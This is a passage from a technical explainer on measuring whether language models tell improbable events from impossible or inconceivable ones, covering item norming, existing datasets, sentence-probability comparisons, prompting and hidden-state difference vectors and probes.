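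The two main kinds of disagreement need different repairs. When someone labels an impossible event "nonsense", the sentence may break a restriction on its verb, as the rainbow probably does, in which case it needs a different word in the slot. When someone labels it "improbable", they have probably thought of a way to do it, and the frame needs a phrase that rules that way out. Some people may also call an impossible event "nonsense" because that is a natural word for a claim that somebody chilled a drink with fire. Asking two separate questions would avoid this ambiguity: "Can you picture what this sentence describes?" and "Could it happen in the real world?" For an impossible item, people should answer yes to the first and no to the second.

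Disagreement about the improbable events is less worrying. Most people who rejected the label "improbable" chose "probable" instead, so 91% of judgments still classed these events as possible.

An experimenter could then keep only the items that at least 80% of raters label as intended. A different threshold would also do, but there must be enough raters to make it unlikely that an item passes by luck. If the true rate of agreement on an item is 63%, it will pass about 22% of the time with ten raters. With 37 raters, roughly the number who judged each ending in the first experiment, it will pass about 1% of the time. Some items will still pass by luck, so a second group of raters should judge the final selection. The experimenter should write perhaps twice as many pairs as the test needs, and drop both sentences in a pair if either fails.

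People rated impossible and inconceivable events almost equally unlikely. Hu and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two sets of ratings, even after adjusting for how common the actions were. But people in the first experiment could mostly tell the two categories apart. Hu and colleagues conclude that people do not separate the impossible from the inconceivable simply by setting thresholds on how likely an event seems. Test writers therefore cannot detect a broken selectional restriction by asking raters how likely an event is.

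The improbable items also have a weakness. Their average rating of 45.6 is about 40 points above that of the impossible items, so a model that represented only likelihood could easily separate the two groups. A physics test needs improbable events that people consider possible but rate almost as low as the impossible ones. The marble and the doughnut might qualify. To check, an experimenter can ask people how likely the event in each sentence is and whether it could happen, then choose pairs with similar likelihood ratings but opposite answers to the second question.

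However, norming cannot show whether the event in a sentence is physically possible, because the raters could all be wrong, for example about pumice. Someone who knows the physics also has to check each sentence and record the answer separately from the ratings.

### Borrowing items from EWoK

Writing and norming hundreds of sentences is slow, so an experimenter might first look for existing ones. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (2024), by Anna Ivanova and colleagues, contains 4,374 items in 11 domains. Lepori and colleagues named it as a precedent. Some of the domains are social, while others cover the physical world, including the properties of materials, how materials and objects behave, and how things are arranged in space.

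Each item has two contexts and two targets. The first target fits the first context and the second target fits the second. An item about left and right might look like this:

| | Context | Target that fits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | The lamp is to the left of the chair. | The chair is to the right of the lamp. |
| **2** | The lamp is to the right of the chair. | The chair is to the left of the lamp. |

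The scoring rule asks whether a model gives each target a higher probability after the context that fits it than after the other one:

*P(target 1 | context 1) > P(target 1 | context 2)*

*P(target 2 | context 2) > P(target 2 | context 1)*

Each comparison uses the same target twice, so the frequency and length of its words cancel out. The design resembles that of the steel ball and the cork, with a context in place of the object and a target in place of the outcome. A model that ignored the contexts would do no better than guessing, which would get half of the comparisons right.

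In 2024, Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 openly available models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters on EWoK. The best model scored 0.80 on average, compared with 0.95 for people, and the models' results varied widely between domains. These scores from early 2024 are a poor guide to how open models perform in late 2026. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a framework for testing many models in the same way, has also included EWoK. But according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, HELM went into maintenance on 1 June 2026, and its developers no longer plan to add evaluations to the official leaderboards. An experimenter who wants a current score will probably have to run the items.

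High scores on EWoK would not show that a model knows which events are physically impossible. In the left-and-right example, the mismatched sentences contradict each other because of what "left" and "right" mean, and they would do so under any laws of nature. Other items also depend on word meanings. For example, a thing that somebody can see through is by definition not opaque. Under the definitions used for the modal categories, such mismatches are closer to the square circle than to the marble in the windowpane, and a model could detect them by knowing what the words mean.

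The collection is still useful as raw material. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* builds its items from templates with interchangeable people, objects and places, so one template yields many sentences. An experimenter could go through the physical domains, discard the templates that depend on word meaning, and rewrite the rest as single sentences that end in a full stop. Each would also need a partner sentence describing an improbable but possible event, because EWoK only contrasts what fits with what does not.

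### Having a model write the drafts

Language models can also write the sentences. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with a system that takes a verb, writes a frame for it, and then writes four sentences that differ only in who performs the action. For "catch", the frame has someone catching a football by hand on a football pitch. A goalkeeper is clearly plausible, a referee somewhat plausible, a hockey player somewhat implausible and a ballerina clearly implausible.

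Baghel and colleagues used 60 verbs and six models. The share of usable sets from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken, depended heavily on the procedure. In the table below, the scratchpad is space for the model to reason in writing before it answers. In the revision procedure, a language model acting as evaluator points out faults for the first model to correct.

| Procedure | Sets that passed every check |
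| --- | --- |
| One attempt, no scratchpad | 16.7% |
| One attempt with scratchpad | 28.3% |
| Revision, no scratchpad | 40.0% |
| Revision with scratchpad | 75.0% |

For a set to count as "usable", the four people in it had to look different from one another, with recognisable clothes or equipment, because some psychologists use pictures. A physics test does not have this requirement. For sentences that nobody will illustrate, the more relevant measure is only whether all four had the intended plausibility. By that measure, GPT-5.1's success rate with the scratchpad rose from 51.7% on one attempt to 86.7% after revision.

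The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the revised sets had to satisfy GPT-5.1, which also judged the final result. Baghel and colleagues also had the open model Qwen3-30B judge the sets. By its judgments, the share of GPT-5.1's sets that passed every check fell from 51.7% before revision to 41.7% after it. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose only from 51.7% to 56.4%. Qwen3-30B agreed with human raters less closely than GPT-5.1 did, so its judgments are not conclusive, but human raters still need to confirm the headline figure of 75.0%.

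Eight undergraduate researchers did rate a sample of 30 sets, or 120 sentences, on a four-point scale. Their average ratings put the four conditions in the intended order, and every neighbouring pair differed reliably. To measure agreement between raters, Baghel and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)*

where *pₒ* is the share of cases in which two raters agree and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The human raters' average agreement with one another was 0.529, and GPT-5.1's average agreement with them was 0.530. On the whole, then, the model was about as good a rater as another person.

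The best evaluator did much worse near the boundary, choosing the intended label for only 57% of the somewhat implausible sentences, such as the one about the hockey player. People also disagreed most about these sentences. A physics test consists largely of such cases, because the improbable sentence in each pair must describe an event that is as strange as it can be while still being possible.

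Half of each pair must also be impossible, not just implausible. A ballerina who catches a football breaks no law of nature, so this procedure can suggest improbable events but does not show that a model can reliably write impossible ones. It also changes the person, whereas a physics item usually changes an object, a material or an outcome. When Baghel and colleagues varied the thing acted on instead of the person, the procedure succeeded with largely different verbs, so an experimenter who cannot find a good counterpart for the windowpane might keep it and replace the marble. "Without leaving a mark, the laser beam passed through the windowpane" is possible, but a laser beam is not a solid object, and a rater would have to decide whether that makes the comparison unfair.

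## What sentence probabilities show and where they mislead

The quickest way to test a model on a minimal pair is to compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it assigns the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would give 50%. Researchers who have tested models on impossible events this way have reported accuracies from nearly perfect to far below chance.

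### Adding or averaging

There are two common scores for a sentence of *n* tokens:

*summed score = log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)*

*per-token score = summed score / n*

If two sentences differ only in the last word, the words before it add the same amount to both summed scores. Subtracting one score from the other therefore leaves only the difference contributed by the last word and the full stop.

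As with total surprisal, extra tokens count against a sentence in the summed score, so a word that the model splits into three tokens tends to score worse than one it keeps as a single token.

Averaging over tokens can overcorrect, because once a model has processed the first piece of a split word, the remaining pieces are often easy to predict. Suppose one candidate word is a single token with a surprisal of 8 bits, and the other has two tokens, the first with a surprisal of 10 bits and the second with almost none. The first word is more probable by the summed score (8 bits against about 10), but the second ranks as more probable when surprisal is averaged per token (about 5 bits against 8).

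This may have affected the results of Hu and colleagues, who averaged surprisal over the tokens of each ending. After they adjusted for modal category, endings that occur more often in text had higher average surprisal in every model, the reverse of the usual effect of frequency. This is possibly because rare endings tend to have more tokens, and the easily predicted ones lower the average. If both words in a pair have the same number of tokens, the two scores always rank the sentences in the same order.

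### Laptops that buy teachers

*Event Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) used summed scores to test five models on 1,215 minimal pairs, counting active and passive versions separately. The models ranged from Google's BERT (2018) to the 30-billion-parameter MPT (2023). In the main set, the sentences in each pair contain the same words in a different order, so word frequency cannot favour either one.

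| Comparison | Example | Models' accuracy | People's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible or impossible | The teacher bought the laptop. / The laptop bought the teacher. | 93–98% | 100% |
| Likely or unlikely | The nanny tutored the boy. / The boy tutored the nanny. | 74–84% | 95% |

The human score is perfect partly because Kauf and colleagues excluded participants whose ratings did not clearly separate possible from impossible sentences. The gap between the two rows is still much larger for the models than for people. The models averaged 89% on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both events are possible, against 96% on the impossible events, so the gap does not depend only on whether a sentence involves two people or a person and an object.

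An obvious weakness of the impossible sentences is that they break selectional restrictions, and Kauf and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied on these violations. An older and much simpler program, which tracks which nouns occur with which verbs and in which roles, got 90% of the same pairs right but did no better than chance on pairs like the nanny and the boy.

Probabilities were much less informative about single sentences than about pairs. Swapping the teacher and the laptop changed people's ratings completely but changed the models' scores only a little. Across the pairs, the correlation between the two sentences' scores was between 0.57 and 0.95, depending on the model and the type of pair. A sentence with common words scored well in either order, so no cut-off on the raw score could sort single sentences into possible and impossible. The models' scores also depended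 on wording. When synonyms replaced the main words, as in "The instructor purchased the computer", the old and new scores correlated at 0.56 at best, compared with 0.90 for people's ratings.

Kauf and colleagues also trained a separate linear probe, a simple classifier, on the hidden states of each layer to tell plausible sentences from implausible ones. For possible and impossible events, probes on the late layers reached the best performance that could be expected given how people had rated the sentences. Probes for likely and unlikely events generally fell short of that.

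Probes trained on sentences about nannies and boys did about equally well on sentences about teachers and laptops, but those trained on teachers and laptops did worse on nannies and boys. This fits the suggestion that a broken selectional restriction leaves its own trace in the hidden states. Probes trained only on active sentences also did much worse on passive ones, so they had partly learned sentence form. A direction trained on one set of impossible sentences could also partly reflect the form of those sentences.

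### From ice to yesterday

None of those pairs contains a physical violation. Hu and colleagues came closer to physics in their third experiment, which used the frames about chilling drinks and baking cakes that they had already normed with people. They tested three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, Meta's family of open models. The five models ranged from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. They also added an ungrammatical ending to each frame, as in "chilling a drink using onto".

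In all five models, average surprisal was lowest for probable endings and rose through improbable, impossible, inconceivable and ungrammatical ones, in that order. The table shows the size of each increase, adjusted for how often each ending occurs in text.

| Model | Probable to improbable | Improbable to impossible | Impossible to inconceivable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word-counting baseline | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
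| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.51 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.87 | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 1.19 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.30 |

The gap between improbable and impossible endings matters most for a physics test, and it was wider in larger models. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a gap of 1.40 means that an impossible ending is about a quarter as probable per token as an improbable one.

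The baseline is an *n*-gram model, which estimates probabilities by counting strings of words:

*p(word | context) = count(context followed by word) / count(context)*

The n-gram model counts strings in the 2.6-trillion-token collection that also supplied the word frequencies, using the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs there. It adds a small constant to every count so that no ending has zero probability. None of its three steps differed reliably from zero. Hu and colleagues conclude that the neural models do more than track which words occur together.

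That conclusion is a little too strong. An *n*-gram model counts exact strings, so if "chilling a drink using" never occurs in the collection, the model falls back on a shorter context, perhaps just "using", and the drink no longer affects the result. It cannot capture the association between cakes and ovens when they appear several words apart in the same recipes, whereas a neural model can. The baseline's failure shows that counting exact strings does not explain the neural models' success, but looser associations between words could still explain some of it.

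Hu and colleagues then tested ten saved versions of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from different points in its training, the first after 2 billion tokens and the last after 2 trillion. OLMo was trained on the same text used for the baseline counts. The ungrammatical endings separated from the rest earliest. The gap between improbable and impossible endings opened later than the gaps between the other neighbouring categories. Young children also have trouble distinguishing the improbable from the impossible, although Hu and colleagues do not claim that models and children learn in the same way.

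Surprisal was a poor measure of differences within a category. It varied widely among the impossible endings, although people gave nearly all of those events almost no chance of happening. If one impossible sentence has high surprisal and another has moderate surprisal, the first does not necessarily describe a worse violation of physics.

The models also separated probable from improbable endings more reliably than Kauf and colleagues' results would suggest. Hu and colleagues suggest that the subject matter explains the difference. It is easy to think of situations where a boy tutors his nanny, but there are few where someone chills a drink with snow.

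### Explorers and brakes

In the studies so far, the possible sentence was often also the more ordinary one, with words that suited its topic. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, set these properties against each other. Their clearest example is a pair:

- The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer.
- The car was given a parking ticket by the brake.

An explorer could write a parking ticket, though few do, and explorers have little to do with cars. A brake is part of a car but cannot write. Michaelov and colleagues tested 35 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained as assistants. Their appendix gives English scores for 40 models. Each comparison used 154 English pairs or 57 Mandarin pairs.

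Most English frames came with five endings. For "The cure for the disease was discovered by the", they were "doctor", "patient", "guest", "medication" and "stamp". The first three make the event possible, but only "doctor" makes it typical. Only "doctor", "patient" and "medication" are related to the topic. The first experiment compared the typical ending with the others. The second compared the two unusual but possible endings with the two impossible ones.

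| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Accuracy of the English models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor (typical, related) | Stamp (unrelated) | 95.5–100% |
| Doctor (typical, related) | Medication (related) | 85.8–98.1% |
| Patient (unusual, related) | Stamp (unrelated) | 87.1–98.7% |
| Patient (unusual, related) | Medication (related) | 69.0–79.4% |
| Guest (unusual, unrelated) | Stamp (unrelated) | 68.4–84.5% |
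| Guest (unusual, unrelated) | Medication (related) | 16.8–42.6% |

In the last row, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability more than half the time. The 25 models tested in Mandarin scored between 22.4% and 50.0% on the equivalent comparison, so none beat chance either.

Larger models were no better at the hardest comparison. Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters had the lowest English score, 16.8%, while the earlier Gemma with 7 billion had 41.3%. Michaelov and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of open models with saved versions from throughout training, in ten sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Accuracy generally rose with training on the other comparisons, but on the hardest one it never rose above chance, and for the larger models it tended to fall. The largest model in the study had only 14 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue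 in the much larger models of 2026.

### Why both results can be right

A sentence's probability reflects whether the event can happen, how typical it is and how well the words suit the topic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a possible event adds 2 points to a sentence's log-probability, a typical event adds another 2 and a related word adds 3. The doctor then scores 7, the patient 5, the medication 3, the guest 2 and the stamp 0. The possible ending scores higher in every comparison in the table except the last, where the guest scores one point below the medication. The real models were most accurate on the comparisons with the largest margins in this example.

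So a model can score below chance and still have learned something about possibility. In the comparison between the guest and the stamp, neither word is typical or related to the topic, yet every English model did better than chance. Possibility, or at least animacy, affected the probabilities, but relatedness affected them more. A statistical analysis by Michaelov and colleagues supports this reading, since relatedness, typicality and word frequency each affected accuracy after adjusting for the other two.

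Matched pairs work better for grammar than for physics. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats a sentence's probability as depending partly on its message and partly on whether it is grammatical. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store" because people mention Cordelia less often, though both sentences are grammatical. In a grammar test, a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence can carry roughly the same message, which keeps the message from affecting the comparison. In a physics test, the messages have to differ because one event is possible and the other is not, so whatever makes people talk about one event more than the other still affects the comparison.

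The size of the surprisal also doesn't show what is wrong with a sentence. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) compared eight models' surprisal on sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" with their surprisal on altered versions. Replacing "cold water" with "cold tears", which are strange but possible to drink, raised surprisal about as much as the ungrammatical "water cold" in seven models, and more in the eighth. "Cold laptops" raised it more than "water cold" in all eight. Hu and colleagues instead found ungrammatical endings more surprising than inconceivable ones. The results may differ because of the kind of grammatical error, since "water cold" keeps the expected words.

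### Brakes are not a test of physics

Kauf and colleagues and Michaelov and colleagues disagree about animacy. Both call their sentences impossible, but a laptop that buys a teacher and a brake that issues a ticket break selectional restrictions. Lepori and colleagues therefore class both sets as inconceivable, and report that directions in hidden states separate such pairs at least as well as probability does in models with 2 billion or more parameters. In the terms used for the physics test, models scored high in Kauf's study at telling probable events from inconceivable ones, and low in Michaelov's at telling improbable events from inconceivable ones. Neither study tested whether a model gives a lower probability to a marble passing through a windowpane than to one passing through a doughnut.

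Hu and colleagues tested physical impossibility but did not vary how closely each ending relates to its frame. A 2022 study by Jones and colleagues, which Michaelov and colleagues describe, comes closest to the missing experiment. In one item, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. Leaves would work and water would not, for physical reasons, and the researchers who wrote the items had balanced how closely the two words relate to the story. BERT and the similar model RoBERTa did not consistently give the workable option a higher probability. OpenAI's GPT-3 did so on average, but the study did not report how often it was right on individual items.

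An experimenter can build the conflict between relatedness and possibility into physics items and then cancel it, using the crossed design of the steel ball and the cork. In this example, every sentence has the form "The diver's solid steel weight … when it fell into the …":

| | …water. | …mercury. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **…floated…** | Impossible | Possible |
| **…sank…** | Possible | Impossible |

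Steel floats on mercury because mercury is denser. Divers have a lot to do with water and very little to do with mercury, so a model will probably give "water" the higher probability in both rows. Suppose the log-probabilities after "floated" are −2 for water and −7 for mercury, and after "sank" they are −1 and −9. By the simple comparison, the model is wrong in the first row and right in the second. The better measure is how much the model's lean towards water changes between the rows:

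*[log p(water | sank) − log p(mercury | sank)] − [log p(water | floated) − log p(mercury | floated)]*

Here the difference is 8 − 5 = 3. Any increase in the probability of "water" due to its association with divers appears in both brackets and cancels out. A positive result means the model shifts probability towards the possible outcome, even though "water" is more probable both times.

A positive result could still come from familiar wording, as with the steel ball and the cork, so the experimenter also needs items in which the possible combinations are as rare in text as the impossible ones.

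### Asking the model instead

The alternative is to ask the model which of two events could happen, which used to work badly for small models. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested three families of models with 7 billion parameters on pairs like the nanny and the boy. Comparing sentence probabilities gave accuracies between 71% and 82%, while accuracy from questions depended on the wording. One version of the Mistral model got 84% when asked which of two numbered sentences was more plausible, but only 50% when given a definition of plausibility and asked for a yes or no on each sentence.

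More capable models are better at answering such questions. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared the two methods in 21 open models, using pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Below 70 billion parameters, probabilities were more accurate. From 70 billion upwards, questions were. Results from 2026 mostly point the same way:

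- Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested whether models know which word a sentence should stress, as in "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK". Questions did worse than probabilities in small models but much better in several larger versions of Google's Gemma 4.
- *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) studied inferences of the kind that take people from "some" to "not all", and found higher accuracy from questions in nearly all models.
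- *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) studied general statements such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria" in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models' answers matched people's ratings better than their probabilities did, probably because the statements had no words in common.

Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write stressed words in capitals without being asked, so such sentences get low probabilities whether the stress is right or wrong. Putting random symbols around the stressed word instead, which is even more unusual, reduced accuracy proportionally more when it was measured from probabilities than when the model chose between two sentences. Sentences about floating bricks are also unlike most of what a model writes, so a direct question might work better for them too. However, none of these studies tested physical violations.

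A model's answers and its sentence probabilities measure different things. Song and colleagues found that both were usually accurate but agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model, so its answers are not reports of its probabilities.

A physics test can both measure sentence probabilities and ask the model to choose between two sentences. The experimenter should ask each question twice, with the sentences in opposite orders, because some models favour whichever option comes first. For most commercial models, asking is the only option, since outsiders cannot see the probabilities. But a model that correctly answers that bricks do not float in mid-air may be drawing on the many texts that say so. The answer alone does not show whether the model represents a floating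 brick as impossible when it processes a story about one.

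## Finding directions for impossibility in hidden states

A model's answers and sentence probabilities come at the end of its computation. Lepori and colleagues look earlier, in the hidden states, for directions that separate the modal categories. They find these directions with contrastive activation addition, which Nina Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2023 to change what a model writes. Lepori and colleagues use it mainly to classify sentences. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

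### Subtracting one full stop from another

Lepori and colleagues start from the 70 items that Hu and colleagues wrote, and turn them into sentences such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer." Each item supplies one minimal pair for any two modal categories. To find the direction from improbable to impossible, the procedure is:

1. Run the two sentences of a pair through the model, one at a time.
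2. At a chosen layer, take the hidden state at the final full stop of each sentence.
3. Subtract the hidden state of the improbable sentence from that of the impossible one.
4. Do the same for every pair and average the differences.

Write *h(x)* for the hidden state at the final full stop of sentence *x*. With *n* pairs, the calculation is

*dᵢ = h(impossible sentence i) − h(improbable sentence i)*

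*v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n*

The average, *v*, is the modal difference vector. To classify a new pair, the experimenter projects both hidden states onto *v* and picks the sentence with the larger projection as the impossible one. The choice is correct if

*h(impossible sentence) · v > h(possible sentence) · v*

Four categories can be paired in six ways, so each model gets six vectors.

The differences are averaged because a single one contains much more than impossibility. Subtracting the snow sentence from the fire sentence also leaves heat, brightness and danger, and subtracting the air fryer sentence from the freezer sentence leaves cold. Incidental differences like these tend to cancel over 70 items, while anything the items have in common remains.

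People rate the impossible events as much less likely than the improbable ones, so *v* may partly reflect likelihood. Related concepts can overlap in hidden states. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that, in a model with 32 billion parameters, the direction from false statements to true ones was roughly parallel to the direction from invalid arguments to valid ones, even though a valid argument can have a false conclusion.

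A small example in two dimensions shows the whole method. Suppose three pairs give the differences (1.5, −0.2), (1.2, 0.4) and (1.8, 0.1). Their average is *v* = (1.5, 0.1). Now take a new pair, with the impossible sentence at (1.1, 0.8) and its possible partner at (0.7, 1.5):

*impossible: 1.1 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.73*

*possible: 0.7 × 1.5 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.20*

The impossible sentence has the larger projection, so the method classifies the pair correctly.

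Only the difference between the two hidden states affects this result, so anything that shifts both equally, such as the topic, has no effect. Suppose the pair above is about drinks, and that sentences about cakes lie one unit further along the first dimension. In an otherwise identical cake pair, the impossible sentence would project to 3.23 and the possible one to 2.70. The method would still get both pairs right, but the possible cake sentence would lie further along the direction than the impossible drink sentence, which projects to 1.73. A sentence's projection is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to that of a matched sentence.

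The same distinction between single sentences and pairs appears in research on grammar. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) computed difference vectors between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. Classifying single sentences by their projections onto these vectors, with a fixed cut-off, was generally less accurate than comparing the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair. Comparing the projections of the two sentences was up to 13 percentage points less accurate than comparing their probabilities in small models and up to 7 points more accurate in larger ones.

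### Choosing a layer

A model with 40 layers has 40 hidden states at the full stop, and the experimenter has to pick one. Lepori and colleagues choose the layer by five-fold cross-validation, separately for each pair of categories. They split 70 items, for example, into five groups of 14. At each layer, they compute *v* from four groups and use it to classify the pairs in the fifth, repeating this until every group has served as the test. They choose the layer with the highest accuracy, or the median layer if several tie. If layers 12 to 16 tied, they would use layer 14. They then recompute *v* at that layer from all 70 items.

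The best layer's accuracy is slightly overestimated because it is the highest of many. A bigger risk is that a layer does well on one kind of sentence and badly on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that linear probes trained to separate true from false statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards when the new statements resembled the training ones. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 labelled almost every true statement false and almost every false one true. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds.

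Layer 4 would have scored about as well as the middle layers in cross-validation on the original statements. Taking the median of tied layers gives some protection because it avoids choosing the earliest layer in a long run of good ones. A physics test could also include negated sentences among the pairs used to choose the layer. "The marble did not pass through the windowpane" describes nothing unusual but shares nearly all its words with the impossible sentence.

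Another option is to choose the layer before looking at any results. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used a layer a little less than halfway through each of three models. When they later checked ten depths, this choice had reduced accuracy very little on average. Their sentences concerned truth, sentiment and unanswerable questions, so the best depth for impossibility may be different.

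### From freezers to wings

In their first study, Lepori and colleagues tested whether vectors computed from the 70 items also work on sentences other researchers had written for other purposes. They used 11 open models: four sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion, and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion. The new sentences came from Kauf and colleagues, a 2024 study of possibility judgments by Brandon Goulding and colleagues, and a 2021 study of reading by Mariana Vega-Mendoza and colleagues.

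| Sentences | Use | Why the event cannot happen | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues, impossible | Computing the vectors | It breaks a physical law | Someone baked a cake inside a freezer. |
| Hu and colleagues, inconceivable | Computing the vectors | The verb phrase needs a concrete thing | Someone baked a cake inside a sigh. |
| Goulding and colleagues, impossible | Testing | Other causes, such as biology | Someone is about to be born with 2 wings. |
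| Vega-Mendoza and colleagues, inconceivable | Testing | The verb needs a living thing | The scientific research was funded by the microscope. |
| Kauf and colleagues, inconceivable | Testing | The verb needs a living thing | The laptop bought the teacher. |

All three test sets contain probable and improbable sentences, but only Goulding's contains impossible ones. The result that matters most for a physics test, the separation of improbable from impossible events, therefore comes from a single test set.

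Lepori and colleagues compared the difference vectors with three alternatives:

- **Sentence probability.** The model is correct if it gives the sentence from the more ordinary category the higher summed log-probability.
- **Principal components.** These are the directions along which hidden states vary most. Lepori and colleagues computed the first three from the ends of ordinary Wikipedia sentences, then kept whichever best separated Hu's items. If such a direction did as well as a difference vector, there would be little reason to think that the vector had isolated anything special.
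- **Random directions.** These went through the same selection, so their accuracy shows how much selection alone can achieve.

In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the difference vectors did at least as well as probability on every pair of categories in the test sets, and sometimes much better. They also did better than the principal components and the random directions. Lepori and colleagues plot these accuracies but don't print the numbers. Brown University gives one figure, roughly 85% for categories as close as improbable and impossible, but doesn't say which sentences it refers to.

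The improvement over probability is easiest to interpret on two sets of pairs designed to mislead. Kauf's pairs reorder the same words, so a method that responds only to the words can't tell the two sentences apart. In Vega-Mendoza's pairs, as with the explorer and the brake, the word that suits the topic makes the event inconceivable. For example, "microscope" suits scientific research better than "traveler" does, but a microscope couldn't fund the research and a traveler could. Michaelov and colleagues found that probabilities did worse than chance on such pairs.

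| Method | Same words, different order | Misleading topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference vectors | Good | Good |
| Probability | Good | Systematically wrong |
| Principal components | Poor | Good |
| Random directions | Poor | Poor |

This helps answer the objection that a difference vector might only measure the sentence's probability. Hidden states contain a good deal of information about how probable the preceding text was, and *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) recovered a sentence's log-probability from them moderately well with a simple linear formula. But if the difference vector measured only probability, it would have failed on the travellers and microscopes, as probability itself did.

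The success of the principal components on those pairs calls for some caution, however, because a direction that captures one of the main kinds of variation in Wikipedia is unlikely to be specific to impossibility. It may only separate people from things, which is enough to tell a traveller from a microscope. That distinction would not help in a physics test with a marble and a windowpane, since both are things.

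The six smaller models' difference vectors were less accurate than those of the larger models, and were less accurate than probability at separating probable from inconceivable events. In the conference version of the paper, Lepori and colleagues conclude that these smaller models have no single direction covering both the sigh, which is not concrete, and the laptop, which is not alive. Even larger models could have separate directions for different physical violations, such as one for events that break the rules of heat flow and another for objects that pass through walls.

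The divide at 2 billion parameters may not be due to size alone, because four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of text, a small amount by later standards. Li and Kim's results suggest that size also plays a part. The advantage of their difference vectors over probability correlated at 0.79 with the logarithm of model size, and their models included nine Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data. Either way, an experimenter has little reason to run the physics test on a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

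### The hardest distinction comes last

In the second study, Lepori and colleagues examined when each distinction appears by measuring cross-validated accuracy on Hu's items, which cover all six pairs of categories. They compared models of different sizes, layers at different depths, and versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 saved at different points in training. In all three comparisons, vectors first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible.

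Impossible and inconceivable events are among the first categories to separate, even though people rated Hu's examples of the two almost equally unlikely. If the vectors tracked only how likely people think an event is, these categories should be the hardest to tell apart. Lepori and colleagues suggest that models can detect broken selectional restrictions from which words occur together. Hu and colleagues had already found that the gap in surprisal between improbable and impossible events opens late in training, so that distinction is the hardest to learn by both measures.

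A physics test depends on that last distinction, between improbable and impossible events. If a model scores poorly on solidity, it may be too small, or the experimenter may have chosen too early a layer. The first check is whether the vector separates ordinary improbable and impossible items at all. The order in which the distinctions appear across layers also helps find faulty sentences. If a supposedly physical pair separates clearly in early layers, where improbable and impossible events in general do not, one of its sentences may break a selectional restriction.

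Both studies used models with at most 13 billion parameters, while the largest models of 2026 have more than a trillion. The vectors probably become more accurate as models get larger, but nobody has shown how far this continues. The method also requires access to hidden states, so outside researchers can apply it only to open models.

### Training a probe instead

A difference vector depends only on two averages. A linear probe can also take account of how widely sentences scatter around those averages. The usual kind, logistic regression, learns a direction *w* and an offset *b* from labelled sentences, and turns them into a probability:

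*p(impossible) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))*

Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The offset *b* lets the probe classify a single sentence, whereas a difference vector alone would also need a chosen cut-off.

The two directions can differ a great deal when some dimensions are noisy. Suppose the average impossible sentence lies at (1, 1) and the average possible one at (0, 0), so that the difference vector is (1, 1). Within each class, the first dimension has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. If the noise in the two dimensions is independent, the direction that separates the classes best divides each entry of the difference by the variance:

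*w = (1/4, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4)*

This direction gives the noisy dimension almost no weight. If the distributions are bell-shaped, the adjusted direction scores a random impossible sentence higher than a random possible one about 93% of the time, compared with about 75% for the difference vector.

Sadeghi and Becker measured the effect in real models. Their general formula for the direction is

*w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ*

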